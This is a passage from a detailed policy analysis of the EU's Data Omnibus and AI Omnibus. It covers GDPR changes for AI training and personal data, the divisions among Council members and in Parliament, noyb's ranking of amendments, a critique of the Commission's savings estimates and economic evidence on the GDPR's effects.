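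For some systems, the gap would last beyond December 2027. Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The postponement gives providers 16 more months to bring hiring and lending systems to market under this exemption. Many AI systems change often, but it is uncertain whether retraining the same model on newer data would count as a significant design change.

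Defenders of the timetable can reply that the GDPR applies throughout. A developer still needs a legal basis, has to assess high risks in advance and must answer to an authority. Its duties also cover the quality of the training data. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB recommends using reliable sources, recording when the developer collected each item and validating the data before training, so that the personal data are accurate. Regulators are acting on these duties, too. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had recently been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and related model training.

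This reply is convincing for people whose posts end up in a training set, because the high-risk rules would do little for them anyway. It is weaker for people whom a system assesses, because the amendments would loosen some of the GDPR duties it relies on, and because the GDPR mainly binds controllers and processors. If the company in Rotterdam let clients run its software on their own computers, it might never handle their applicants' data. Each client would then be responsible under the GDPR for a system it could not inspect. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the company to tell clients about the software's accuracy and limits, but until then they have to negotiate for that information.

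Lawmakers could close the most serious gap by delaying the change to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions until the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. The delay would not burden developers at the training stage.

### Two assessments in one document

The AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment in addition to the GDPR's impact assessment. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that score borrowers and certain insurers. The fundamental rights assessment covers rights such as non-discrimination as well as data protection. The AI Omnibus postponed this duty, so banks have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for it.

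The GDPR and AI Act assessments share much of their content. In both, a bank has to describe how it uses its credit model, who could suffer from errors and what it will do about them. Under the amended Article 27, the bank may refer to the relevant parts of its GDPR assessment or copy them into the AI Act one. Roccia reports that the EDPB may go further and accept a single document for both. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told a conference that an organisation that needs the AI Act assessment will most likely need the GDPR one too, but that the reverse is not necessarily true.

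The savings depend on whether the forms for the two assessments are compatible. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, has to produce a questionnaire for the AI Act assessment. Under the Data Omnibus, the EDPB would prepare a common template for the GDPR assessment. If the two bodies do not coordinate, the bank will be allowed to combine its assessments but will have to do so using forms that do not match.

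### Several supervisors for one system

A single chatbot can have several supervisors. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone enforces the AI Act against the provider if the same company or group of companies developed both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and some bank and police systems. If a separate company deploys the chatbot, a national market surveillance authority supervises that company. Data protection authorities still supervise how all these providers and deployers use personal data, and the EDPB and the EDPS maintain that these authorities are also the first to supervise the use of sensitive data under Article 4a.

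The data protection authorities had hoped to request AI Act documents directly from providers, as the 2024 version of Article 77 allowed. They must now go through the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the documents without undue delay. They keep their GDPR powers to demand information from controllers and processors, so the change matters most for a vendor that is neither, like the company in Rotterdam if its software runs only on clients' computers. The new procedure also depends on a market surveillance authority having been appointed. Member states were still reporting on their work to appoint these authorities at a meeting in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

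In regulatory sandboxes, data protection authorities take part in supervision when a project involves personal data. They cannot then fine a participant under the GDPR for something it did in good faith on their guidance. The EDPB asked for a formal advisory role in the new EU-level sandbox and an observer's seat on the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the AI Act, but the final text includes neither.

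The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact, but these have been slow to arrive. In late 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor expected them by early 2026 (Andrews, 2025, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026, an EU official promised a draft in the coming months and said the work would not wait for the legislative amendments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). By June, the plan was to publish a draft soon and adopt the final version by the end of the year. There was still no sign of a public draft in early December.

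The guidelines are due to cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Their advice on Article 4a should remain valid, because that article is now law. If the Data Omnibus passes, any parts on automated decisions, leftover sensitive data or GDPR impact assessments may need rewriting. A company that bases its procedures on the first version could therefore have to revise them within a year or two.

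## How the member states and Parliament have divided

The governments and Parliament have not yet settled the text that will determine how much of the joint guidelines needs rewriting. Between February and June 2026, the governments' drafts removed most of the Commission's proposals on AI and the definition of personal data. A group of governments then stopped the June draft, and by October the Council had restored part of what it had removed.

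### The Cypriot drafts

The country that holds the Council presidency writes the drafts. Denmark held it when the Commission published its proposal, and Cyprus took over in January 2026.

The first Cypriot draft, dated 20 February, deleted the new definition of personal data. Agence Europe reported that several governments had already objected to the definition as a "substantial change" to the GDPR. The April draft deleted the article on AI, and the May draft replaced it with only a recital.

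By then the presidency thought most of the GDPR work was done. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note to the ambassadors dated 1 June, reports "substantive progress and convergence" on most of the GDPR provisions after nine meetings. It asks the ambassadors for guidance on trade secrets, browser signals for cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents, but not on AI or pseudonymised data. This was a misjudgement, because both subjects helped to stop the draft three weeks later.

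The presidency explained its choices in a second note, which the Council of the EU circulated on 11 June. It gave three main reasons for leaving out Article 88c:

- The safeguards in the article largely repeated duties that the GDPR already contains.
- Special conditions for AI could create a separate regime and prejudge the balancing test in individual cases.
- Singling out one legal basis would sit badly with the principle that the GDPR does not rank them.

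The first reason is weak when applied to the unconditional right to object, because the GDPR does not provide one for AI training. The second is more interesting because it is close to the objection noyb raised in the autumn against the Council's own article, and the presidency that knew the drafts best had seen the same risk.

The presidency accepted that a "subjective" definition of personal data would relieve some companies of duties. But whether data were personal would then depend on each company's capabilities and internal organisation, which would make supervision considerably more complex.

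Cyprus had already begun to make concessions. Its June draft restored a definition of scientific research, extended the deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and wrote the main point of *EDPS v SRB* into the article on pseudonymisation. It also dropped the browser signals. *EU governments' talks on digital simplification rules fail to reach consensus* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reports that a majority of ambassadors asked on 8 June for the signals to be removed. Rijo dates the removal to 18 June, but the presidency's note shows it happened a week earlier.

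### What the governments asked for in June

Governments' written comments on two drafts show why these concessions were not enough. Twenty governments commented on the May draft, in the Council of the EU document that records Denmark's regret about the lost simplification. Fourteen commented on the June draft, in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026).

Denmark found it "increasingly hard to support the current direction" and wanted the governments to discuss whether the draft as a whole still met the political aim of simplification. Germany said it could not accept the text and warned that Chancellor Friedrich Merz might raise the lack of ambition at that week's summit of EU leaders.

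| Government | On AI | On personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bring back Article 88c without its last clause | State in an article that data are not personal for a holder who cannot identify anyone |
| Czechia | Bring back Article 88c before agreeing a mandate | Binding rules from the Commission instead of an EDPB opinion |
| Denmark | Regretted the loss of Article 88c | Preferred to settle the definition in an article |
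| Poland | Keep discussing Article 88c, with different wording | Treat pseudonymised data as personal but attach fewer duties to them |
| France | Accepted the recital, apart from a passage on artists | Accepted the unchanged definition |
| Austria | No specific request in these comments | Keep the current definition |

The last clause of Article 88c contained the unconditional right to object, which was the article's most useful protection. So this right was probably what Germany wanted to remove, even though Germany was the article's strongest supporter.

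Poland's idea deserves more attention than it got. Under it, a laboratory with coded patient records would remain subject to the GDPR but would not, for example, have to answer access requests from people it cannot identify. This would avoid the result of the relative reading, under which the laboratory has either every duty or none. But lawmakers would have had to decide which duties to drop, and that would have taken longer than adopting an existing ruling.

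The Netherlands, by contrast, asked the presidency to delete the paragraph based on *EDPS v SRB*, or at least the words suggesting that a person might no longer be identifiable. It was also disappointed to lose the browser signals, which it considered the right solution to cookie fatigue.

France is harder to place in one camp. In its comments, it did not object to the rest of the GDPR text, which left the definition of personal data unchanged. Yet in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, Pisonero Hernández lists France with Germany among the governments that wanted to strengthen protection for trade secrets and deal with cookies separately. Czechia sided with Germany on AI but opposed the new text on trade secrets. A concession to one government could therefore lose the presidency the support of another that agreed with it on most other points.

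### Why the June mandate failed

Cyprus still hoped to finish before its presidency ended on 30 June. The Austrian parliament's document register lists Cyprus's draft mandate for the ambassadors' meeting of 26 June. The ambassadors never decided on it, and the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) of that week's meetings does not list the Digital Omnibus among the discussion items.

According to the Czech trade association AAVIT, in *Digital Omnibus: Council Negotiations Postponed* (2026), Germany led Czechia, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria in asking for more time, and the item came off the agenda. AAVIT had campaigned for the postponement and calls it a success, so it may overstate its own part, but its account fits the official record and the governments' comments.

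The request was hard to refuse because the eight governments represent about half of the EU's population. A mandate needs the support of 15 governments representing at least 65 per cent of the population, and four governments can block it if they represent more than 35 per cent. Cyprus therefore could not have adopted its text against all eight, even with the support of the other 19.

Pressure from outside the Council had also grown. By 29 May, more than 20 technology associations had warned governments against weakening the proposal, according to *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026), and more than 30 later signed the appeal that AAVIT supported. On 16 June, the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, publicly blamed governments for weakening the GDPR part, according to Paulic's *Michael McGrath criticises EU27's lack of ambition on simplification*. None of this proves that lobbying changed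 a government's position, and Denmark had complained about the lost simplification before McGrath spoke. But the pressure made it easier for governments to ask for a delay and present the delay as a sign of ambition.

### The Irish presidency and the German exemption

Ireland took over the Council presidency on 1 July and brought back an article on AI in its September draft. It also replaced the Cypriot article on pseudonymisation with one that resembles a joint proposal Germany and Sweden made in June, with Danish support.

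The German-Swedish proposal already contained the main rules of Article 25a, including the exceptions for processors and for data passed to someone who can identify people. It would have applied them to all data, whereas Article 25a, as Cornelißen summarises it, covers only pseudonymised data and adds guidance from the EDPB.

Some member states still objected to the new texts. In early October, Ströbele Romero reported that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia opposed the article on AI, arguing that the GDPR should remain technologically neutral. In the spring, Latvia had raised the same objection to the exception for sensitive data. Spain wanted companies to remain obliged to justify using real personal data, which they would then have to anonymise. The presidency added the reference to the right to object under Article 21 after some governments asked for it.

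Germany caused a further delay in late September when it stopped a vote in Brussels and proposed to exempt certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether. They would form a new category of "low-risk processors", an idea from the German government's July reform package. In an earlier headline, the news site netzpolitik.org said that 99 per cent of German companies would be exempt.

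Such an exemption would go much further than the rest of the omnibus. A company's size is a poor measure of what it does with data. A plumber with an address book presents little risk, but a start-up with six employees can scrape millions of profiles or fine-tune a model on medical records. Nobody had negotiated the criteria that would determine whether such a start-up qualified as low-risk. Ströbele Romero reports that observers considered the idea unrealistic and that some of Germany's usual allies did not support it.

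On 7 October, the ambassadors discussed the presidency's compromise but did not adopt it. The presidency then strengthened the protection of trade secrets, which was one of Germany's red lines, according to Rijo. It also added the report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. The report may have been meant as a substitute for the exemption, since it addresses the same complaint without changing anyone's duties. The ambassadors agreed to this text on 21 October.

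### Who voted against the mandate

Accounts differ on how Germany voted on the mandate. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, while noyb said in its 23 October statement on AI that Germany supported the text. The Council's summary records of ambassadors' meetings usually give the result and any statements by governments, but not a list of votes, so one has to choose between the two accounts.

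The netzpolitik.org article is the better source. It appeared the day after the vote, names all three governments and gives Germany's reasons, citing government sources. An article with this much detail is unlikely to have the vote wrong. Germany wanted the effects of the cookie rules assessed before it agreed to them. It also wanted websites to have to wait only three months before asking for consent again, with exceptions that would let them ask sooner.

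Both accounts may also be partly true. Germany had campaigned for an article on AI since the spring and got one, so it is fair to say it supported that part of the text, but it evidently rejected the package as a whole.

The three governments' positions had little in common. Germany had spent months asking for a more ambitious reform. Estonia had supported leaving the definition of personal data alone and opposed the article on AI, so it probably thought the reform went too far. Austria also wanted to keep the definition, but it had rejected the early October compromise for giving companies too little legal certainty. Together the three represent about 21 per cent of the EU's population, well short of a blocking minority. No single change to the text would have satisfied all of them, which may be why the presidency went ahead without them.

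The October majority was therefore less united than the result suggests. It included governments that had wanted Article 88c back and others, such as Spain, that had wanted tighter conditions. In trilogue, some governments may be glad to accept changes that Parliament asks for, such as the unconditional right to object.

### Parliament's two rapporteurs

Two committees share responsibility for the Data Omnibus in Parliament. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, is rapporteur for the civil liberties committee, and Aura Salla, a Finn from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), is rapporteur for the industry committee. They wrote the joint draft report of June 2026 and have to find a compromise between the amendments, of which Kaljurand said there were over 1,500, including those on the Data Act and cybersecurity.

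Their public positions are far apart. Kaljurand said at an event held by the consumer organisation BEUC that there were "no compromises" on data protection for her, and that she could not imagine Europe becoming more competitive by eroding fundamental rights. A day later, Salla called for "a real deregulation agenda" at a *Financial Times* event. She argued that Europe would never have leading technology companies unless it let them use data, and accused the Social Democrats of not wanting to change the GDPR at all.

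Salla would prefer European data to stay in Europe for European companies to use, but she would include it in trade talks with the United States so that American firms at least had to pay for it. The GDPR amendments would not achieve either aim, because Article 88bis applies to any controller under the GDPR. A large American developer could rely on it as easily as a European start-up.

The distribution of seats gives Salla an advantage. When Parliament first met after the 2024 election, the EPP had 188 of the 720 seats. The Social Democrats, the liberal Renew group, the Greens and the Left had 312 between them, 49 short of a majority. The EPP can seek a majority either with the Social Democrats and Renew or with the three groups to its right, which had 187 seats. Kaljurand has no comparable alternative and needs the support of the EPP or many of its members.

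A majority on the right is not certain, though. Some members of both the far right and the far left want to exclude AI development from the definition of scientific research. Groups often split on privacy, and none has yet voted in plenary on the article on AI or the definition of personal data.

### How noyb graded the amendments

The most detailed evidence of where the political groups stand comes from the campaigner noyb. In October, it graded more than 1,000 amendments to the Omnibus's GDPR and ePrivacy parts by whether they would weaken or strengthen privacy. It published the grades for each member and group in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. A group's score is the number of strengthening amendments minus the number of weakening ones. The last column below shows the share of each group's graded amendments that noyb considers weakening.

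| Group | Weakening | Strengthening | No effect on score | Score | Share weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 8 | 25 | 47 | +17 | 10% |
| Social Democrats | 25 | 37 | 105 | +12 | 15% |
| The Left | 12 | 24 | 57 | +12 | 13% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 23% |
| Renew (liberal) | 30 | 30 | 58 | 0 | 25% |
| Members without a group | 12 | 7 | 32 | -5 | 24% |
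| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 49 | 24 | 44 | -25 | 42% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 89 | 25 | 71 | -64 | 48% |
| EPP | 248 | 24 | 100 | -224 | 67% |

The EPP's very low score partly reflects how many amendments its members tabled, but the group also has the highest share of weakening amendments. According to noyb, the EPP's amendments would narrow the scope of privacy protection and create far-reaching exceptions for high-risk AI. Salla's personal score is -35. Oliver Schenk, who follows the file for the EPP in the civil liberties committee, has a score of -52.

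The ranking depends on noyb's own judgment of what weakens privacy, and noyb opposes most of the omnibus. A member who supports the higher threshold for reporting data breaches might lose a point, even though the data protection authorities appear to support that change too. The ranking also counts every amendment equally, whether it removes coded data from the GDPR or gives companies another day to report a breach.

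The scores for individual members are less reliable than those for groups, because members often sign the same amendments. Five members of the Patriots group, for example, have the same figures and a score of -20 each. Defending the current law also seems to add little to a score. Renew members hold five of the top ten places in noyb's separate list of those who pushed back against the Commission's proposals, yet their group's overall score is zero.

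The ranking is still useful as an index, because noyb lists the amendments and readers can check a grade against the text. It is a weaker guide to how members will vote, because many tabled few amendments or none, and groups usually bargain away their demands before a vote.

### From the committees to trilogue

In the spring, campaigners expected the governments to protect the GDPR. Naranjo and Day's *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, published by the civil liberties network Liberties after the AI Omnibus deal in May, describes the Council as defending the GDPR's core protections and Parliament as possibly more willing to reduce them. By 12 October, noyb thought that only Parliament could still save the GDPR. The Irish drafts had changed campaigners' view of the Council, but Parliament's majorities had not become more favourable to noyb's side.

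In March, EU leaders called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026. The Data Omnibus will miss that date because Parliament does not expect to have a position until February 2027. The Council has announced that the Irish presidency will lead the talks, but Ireland's term ends on 31 December, so Lithuania will probably open the trilogue. Greece will take over in July 2027 if the talks last that long.

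Parliament's vote will matter more for the definition of personal data than for whether the final text includes an article on AI. The Commission and the Council both want such an article, so Parliament could keep it out only by rejecting it outright and holding to that position. But the Commission and the Council disagree on the definition. If the EPP wins a majority for a narrower definition, the governments will have to defend a compromise that took them eight months to reach. If Parliament leaves the definition alone, the negotiators can concentrate on Article 25a and which safeguards to attach to AI training.

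## Who would gain, and what the evidence shows

Parliament will have to vote on the Data Omnibus based mostly on predictions, with few measurements. The Commission expects large savings and more AI innovation, while critics expect the largest American platforms to benefit most. Both claims can be at least partly checked against existing figures.

### How the Commission reached five billion euros

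The European Commission's *Digital package*, a set of questions and answers for the public, promises companies savings of up to 5 billion euros by 2029. The calculation is in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied both proposals. It combines three years of recurring savings, at up to 1.34 billion euros a year, with one-off savings of 1.04 billion. Grouping the individual items gives this breakdown:

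| Source of savings for businesses | By 2029, in million euros | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie rules | 2,460 | 49% |
| Changes to the AI Act | 1,288 | 26% |
| Lighter rules for custom-made cloud services | 1,016 | 20% |
| Other data-sharing rules | 162 | 3% |
| Single portal for incident reports | 125 | 2% |
| All other GDPR changes, including Article 88c on AI | No estimate | – |

A quarter of the total therefore comes from the AI Omnibus, which is already law. The 5 billion includes nothing for the proposed article on legitimate interest for AI, or for the changes to the definition of personal data and the rules on access requests and automated decisions. The Commission says compliance costs vary too much between companies for precise figures. It still predicts that the legitimate interest article "will significantly bolster AI innovation for all entrepreneurs".

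The Commission could have made a rough estimate for some of these changes. According to a survey it cites, authorities received an average of 363 breach reports a day in the year to January 2025, or about 132,000 over the year. If each report takes ten hours of work at 33.50 euros an hour, the average labour cost the Commission uses elsewhere, even ending all breach reporting would save companies about 44 million euros a year, around a twentieth of the predicted savings on cookies.

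The cookie estimate depends on several assumptions. The Commission starts with 10 million active websites, of which 41 per cent show a banner at an average cost of 400 euros a year. It then assumes that half of these sites will no longer need one, which gives a saving of 820 million euros a year.

The Commission bases its cost per site on a 2014 estimate of 900 euros over a website's life, adjusted for inflation of 2 per cent a year. That should give about 1,120 euros, but the Commission uses 1,200. The assumption that half the banners will disappear has a larger effect on the estimated saving. This assumption appears to rest on an estimate that 60 per cent of cookies will no longer need consent, but a site needs a banner if even one of its cookies requires consent. If only a fifth of the sites could remove their banners, the saving would fall to 328 million euros a year.

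The Commission also values the time that people spend on cookie banners, though it leaves this out of the 5 billion. It estimates that this time would be worth 11.2 billion euros a year if leisure were valued as highly as work, and then reduces that to between 30 and 70 per cent. Seventy per cent of 11.2 billion is 7.8 billion, but the Commission gives 5.6 billion. It also counts all this time as a saving, although many banners would remain.

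The staff document describes the total as "at least" 5 billion euros, but this figure uses the top of every range. Using the bottom of each range in the same table gives 4.6 billion euros.

The timetable is a bigger problem. The savings promised by the end of 2029 are already out of date, because the Commission assumed that the changes would apply from early 2027. Under the Council's text, member states would have 24 months to write the cookie rules into national law. If the EU adopted that text in mid-2027 and governments used all the time allowed, companies would have only half a year of savings by the end of 2029, worth about 410 million euros instead of 2.46 billion. Savings would continue in later years.

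The figures also don't subtract any costs. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, points out that the Commission calls its calculations a cost-benefit analysis but estimates only savings. For example, the Commission expected companies to save 223 million euros a year if they no longer had to make sure that staff understand the AI they use, and governments and the Commission encouraged training instead. It did not estimate what the public programmes would cost.

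### The missing impact assessment

Before proposing important laws, the Commission normally publishes an impact assessment that compares several options and their effects. An agreement between the EU institutions requires an impact assessment for initiatives "expected to have significant economic, environmental or social impacts". The European Ombudsman quotes this agreement in an inquiry into other urgent proposals.

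In the memorandum to the proposal, the European Commission says it did not prepare a full assessment because the amendments are "targeted and technical" and do not offer several policy options worth comparing. The staff document is meant to provide the necessary analysis instead.

This is reasonable for some of the package, such as the common template for impact assessments under the GDPR. It is much less convincing for the article on AI, because the negotiations have since produced the options that the Commission said did not exist. Governments have considered a binding article with four safeguards, an explanatory recital, no provision at all, and an article without most of the safeguards. The Commission could have compared at least the first three with the current law.

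The two official claims are also hard to reconcile. If the article will significantly increase innovation, it has a significant economic impact and the agreement calls for an assessment. If it only confirms what courts already accept, an assessment may be unnecessary, but there is little reason to expect it to increase innovation much.

AK Europa rejects the Commission's reasoning altogether and accuses it of using a procedure meant for minor corrections to make far-reaching changes. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break, your rights are not* makes a similar complaint about the wider series of omnibus laws. Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for Parliament's internal market committee, separates administrative simplification from more substantive changes to safeguards. That distinction would have been a sensible way to decide which amendments needed a full assessment.

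The omission creates some legal risk. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Court of Justice does not always require a formal impact assessment, but lawmakers must have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The Court applied a similar principle when it struck down the rules on publishing farm subsidies. A challenge would be most serious if the final text included the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, since no one has estimated how much data would lose the GDPR's protection. The think tank also reports that the Ombudsman, who cannot annul laws, made a preliminary finding of maladministration over the preparation of an earlier omnibus on sustainability.

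Parliament could still supply some of the missing evidence. MLex's *Digital Omnibus impact assessment on cookies expected in October, EU lawmaker says* reports that Marina Kaljurand wanted work to continue while members waited for the cookie assessment. Cookies were the one GDPR-related subject for which the Commission had already produced detailed figures.

### What economists have measured since 2018

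The economic case for easier use of data is that legal uncertainty delays products or keeps them out of Europe, and that compliance costs burden small firms most, because a company with eight employees may need much the same legal advice as one with eight hundred.

In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard by about a month because the Irish data protection authority wanted more information. Meta put off training AI on Europeans' posts for eleven months. European users had to wait for these products, but it is less clear that European developers lost anything, since the delays kept two American competitors out of the European market for longer.

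The best-known study of the GDPR's effect on investment is *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018) by Jia, Jin and Wagman. It compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Relative to American firms, EU firms had 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week and raised 39.6 per cent less per deal on average. The comparison controls for worldwide trends, but it covers only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how authorities would apply the new law. The American market may also have grown for other reasons.

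In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In their economic model, the loss of new apps reduced the benefit to users by about a third in the long run. These very large effects deserve some caution, because most apps are available worldwide, so it is hard to find a comparable group that the law did not affect, and because the model does not include the value of the privacy that users gained.

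*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, is the study closest to AI. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider. Compared with similar American firms, EU firms stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computing power after the GDPR. The researchers calculated that the law had the same effect as a 20 per cent increase in the cost of data. This is good evidence that the GDPR changed what companies do, but it does not establish that the change was harmful, because storing less data is one of the law's aims and the figures do not show which deleted records would have been useful.

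Evidence also supports the claim about small firms. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chen, Frey and Presidente compared companies in 61 countries by how much their industry sold to the EU. They found that exposure to the GDPR reduced profits by about 8 per cent on average and by almost twice as much for small technology companies, but found no significant effect on the largest ones.

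*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) reports a similar pattern among companies that supply websites with advertising and analytics tools. The study tracked more than 27,000 websites, which used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU one week after the GDPR took effect. The websites tended to drop smaller suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent and the shares of Google and Facebook grew. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

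The European Commission cites evidence that the GDPR has benefits as well as costs. The French data protection authority estimated that the GDPR had prevented between 585 million and 1.4 billion euros in losses by encouraging companies to invest in cybersecurity. In a survey by the technology company Cisco of more than 2,600 security and privacy professionals in 12 countries, 96 per cent thought that the benefits of privacy spending exceeded its costs. Cisco sells security products, and the respondents were largely assessing the value of their own work, so this result is weak evidence. The same survey indicates that firms with fewer than 250 employees generally reduced their privacy spending between 2021 and 2024, which may mean that much of their compliance cost was a one-time expense.

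Together, the studies make it quite likely that the GDPR reduced some investment and hurt small firms more than large ones, at least at first. They are much weaker evidence about the Data Omnibus, because they all measure the effects of introducing an entire law, mostly before the boom in generative AI, and removing a few provisions will not simply reverse those effects. A start-up that relies on Article 88bis would still have to carry out the three-step test, so it would save money only if the article made the test shorter or its outcome more certain.

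### Large platforms and small developers

Even if easier access to personal data helps AI developers in general, it may not help European ones catch up. The article would apply equally to every company, but companies with more data would gain more from permission to use it. If, for example, the new rules let every company train on another tenth of its customers' records, a platform with 250 million European users would gain the records of 25 million people, while a start-up with 50,000 customers would gain the records of 5,000.

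No public register shows how much personal data each company holds, but user numbers give a rough indication. In April 2023, the Commission published its first list under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. American organisations ran 15 of the 19 services and Chinese companies ran two. The other two were the German fashion retailer Zalando and the Dutch travel site Booking.com, which has an American parent. Facebook and Instagram each reported about 250 million users, compared with 83 million for Zalando.

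The Jacques Delors Centre reports that the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told the Commission to avoid "creating new advantages for foreign tech incumbents". Publishers told the Commission in its consultations that cookie rules put them at a disadvantage to platforms whose users have accounts. The Centre adds that companies with large legal departments are better at exploiting unclear rules, and that Europe's fragmented market and lack of investment probably hold back innovation more than regulation does.

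The argument about platforms has two problems. First, Meta has been training on Europeans' public posts since May 2025, so the article would give it more certainty about using data it already uses. Second, user numbers are a poor guide to the value of data for specialised AI. A European hospital group may hold records that are far more useful for a diagnostic model than Facebook's data, and a bank has better data for predicting which borrowers will repay.

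Companies that have data but have been too cautious to train on them would probably change their behaviour most. Many are established European banks, insurers, retailers and manufacturers. This supports the Commission's claim that European businesses would benefit, but it is less encouraging for people who want new European rivals to the largest AI developers. Young companies with few customers would still depend on scraping, licences and public datasets. The article would give them some legal certainty, but it would give the same certainty to every competitor that scrapes the same websites.

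For the same reason, the choice of safeguards may affect competition. A platform can comply with an unconditional right to object simply by adding a button to its settings, but a small company that scrapes the web has to find one person's posts among billions of pages. A strong safeguard could favour large platforms unless lawmakers combined it with a shared tool, such as a common register of objections. Removing the safeguard would help the small company, but it would also free the platform from a duty it can easily meet.

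### What the surveys asked

Kitson reports that 64 per cent of compliance professionals in the Irish survey opposed the plan on AI. Another 20 per cent supported it, saying that it would simplify compliance and reduce red tape, and 16 per cent expected no effect on privacy. Kitson describes the proposal as allowing organisations to use personal data for AI "without first obtaining consent" but does not give the exact survey question. If the question used similar words, some respondents may have thought that the law currently requires consent.

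Some respondents also seem to have known little about the reforms. When asked about the delay to the high-risk rules, 22 per cent said they knew nothing about the AI Omnibus, which had been law for months. The survey is therefore best read as showing that professionals are uneasy about AI and customer data.

Ordinary users appear to be even more sceptical. In 2025, the pollster GfK surveyed 1,000 German users of Facebook and Instagram for noyb, and only 7 per cent wanted Meta to use their data for AI. noyb was campaigning against Meta's plan at the time. The answers also reflect what people think of Meta, and a hospital asking to train a model on scans would probably get more support.

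People's behaviour is harder to interpret. According to an advertising industry study that the European Commission cites, 54 per cent of users often accept all cookies and 26 per cent reject them all, in both cases without making an informed decision. The first figure mostly shows that people want the banner to go away, not that they don't mind sharing data. Similarly, the number of people who object to AI training is a poor measure of how many approve of it, because many never see the notice.

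The Commission's consultation was not a representative survey either. Companies and business associations submitted 63 per cent of the roughly 500 responses to its call for evidence, and individual citizens submitted fewer than 10 per cent. Such a consultation helps identify which rules cause practical problems, but it can't show how the public would weigh those problems against privacy.

### The complaint that the reform does too little

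Parts of industry consider the reform too slow and too small. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) described industry complaints about the pace of deregulation in July, while digital rights groups complained that it went too far. The Italian think tank I-Com (2026) had noted in February that many feared for fundamental rights while others considered the simplification too modest.

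Most AI developers would gain only modestly, because they would still need a legal basis, notices, security measures, contracts with suppliers and often an impact assessment. The cookie reform could also disappoint businesses. Publishers wanted to rely on legitimate interest even for personalised advertising, and German industry associations complained that the Commission's version would make the rules "more complicated".

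But not all businesses want a larger reform. At a meeting with the Commission in July 2025, businesses warned that reopening the whole GDPR could create uncertainty after they had invested in complying with it. This is a good argument against Germany's proposal to exempt most companies, because companies near the boundary of any new exemption would need legal advice on whether it applied to them. The Commission also plans to examine the combined effect of its digital laws in a separate "fitness check", which it expects to finish in early 2027. Companies may therefore face further changes before they have adjusted to these.

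### Would better enforcement achieve more?

Participants at the same meeting complained that authorities applied the GDPR inconsistently, and asked for templates and more consistent decisions. Berjon supports this approach on economic grounds, arguing that investment requires dependable protections and predictable enforcement. On this view, a developer can cope with a strict rule more easily than with one whose meaning depends on which authority handles the case.

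Breach reports suggest that the GDPR is applied unevenly. Between May 2018 and January 2025, Dutch organisations reported 171,140 breaches and Italian ones 11,096, according to figures cited by the European Commission. That is about 50 times as many per person in the Netherlands. The gap probably exists because organisations and authorities in the two countries have different ideas about what to report, since Dutch organisations are very unlikely to lose data 50 times as often.

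noyb argues that the main problem is weak enforcement. It calculated from official statistics that only 1.3 per cent of cases before data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Fines are an incomplete measure, since an authority can also order changes or settle a complaint. In another noyb survey, from 2024, 74 per cent of more than 1,000 data protection professionals said that an authority would find relevant violations at an average company. The respondents chose to take part and may not be typical. If they are even roughly right, however, companies that follow the law are competing with many that do not, and relaxing the law would reward the second group.

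The EU has already adopted one remedy, a regulation on GDPR procedure that will apply from April 2027. It sets deadlines for cross-border investigations, normally 15 months, with a possible extension for complex cases. This should help with cases like those against the large platforms, if the authorities have enough staff to meet the deadlines. The Data Omnibus may start to apply at about the same time, which would make it hard to tell which law caused any improvement.

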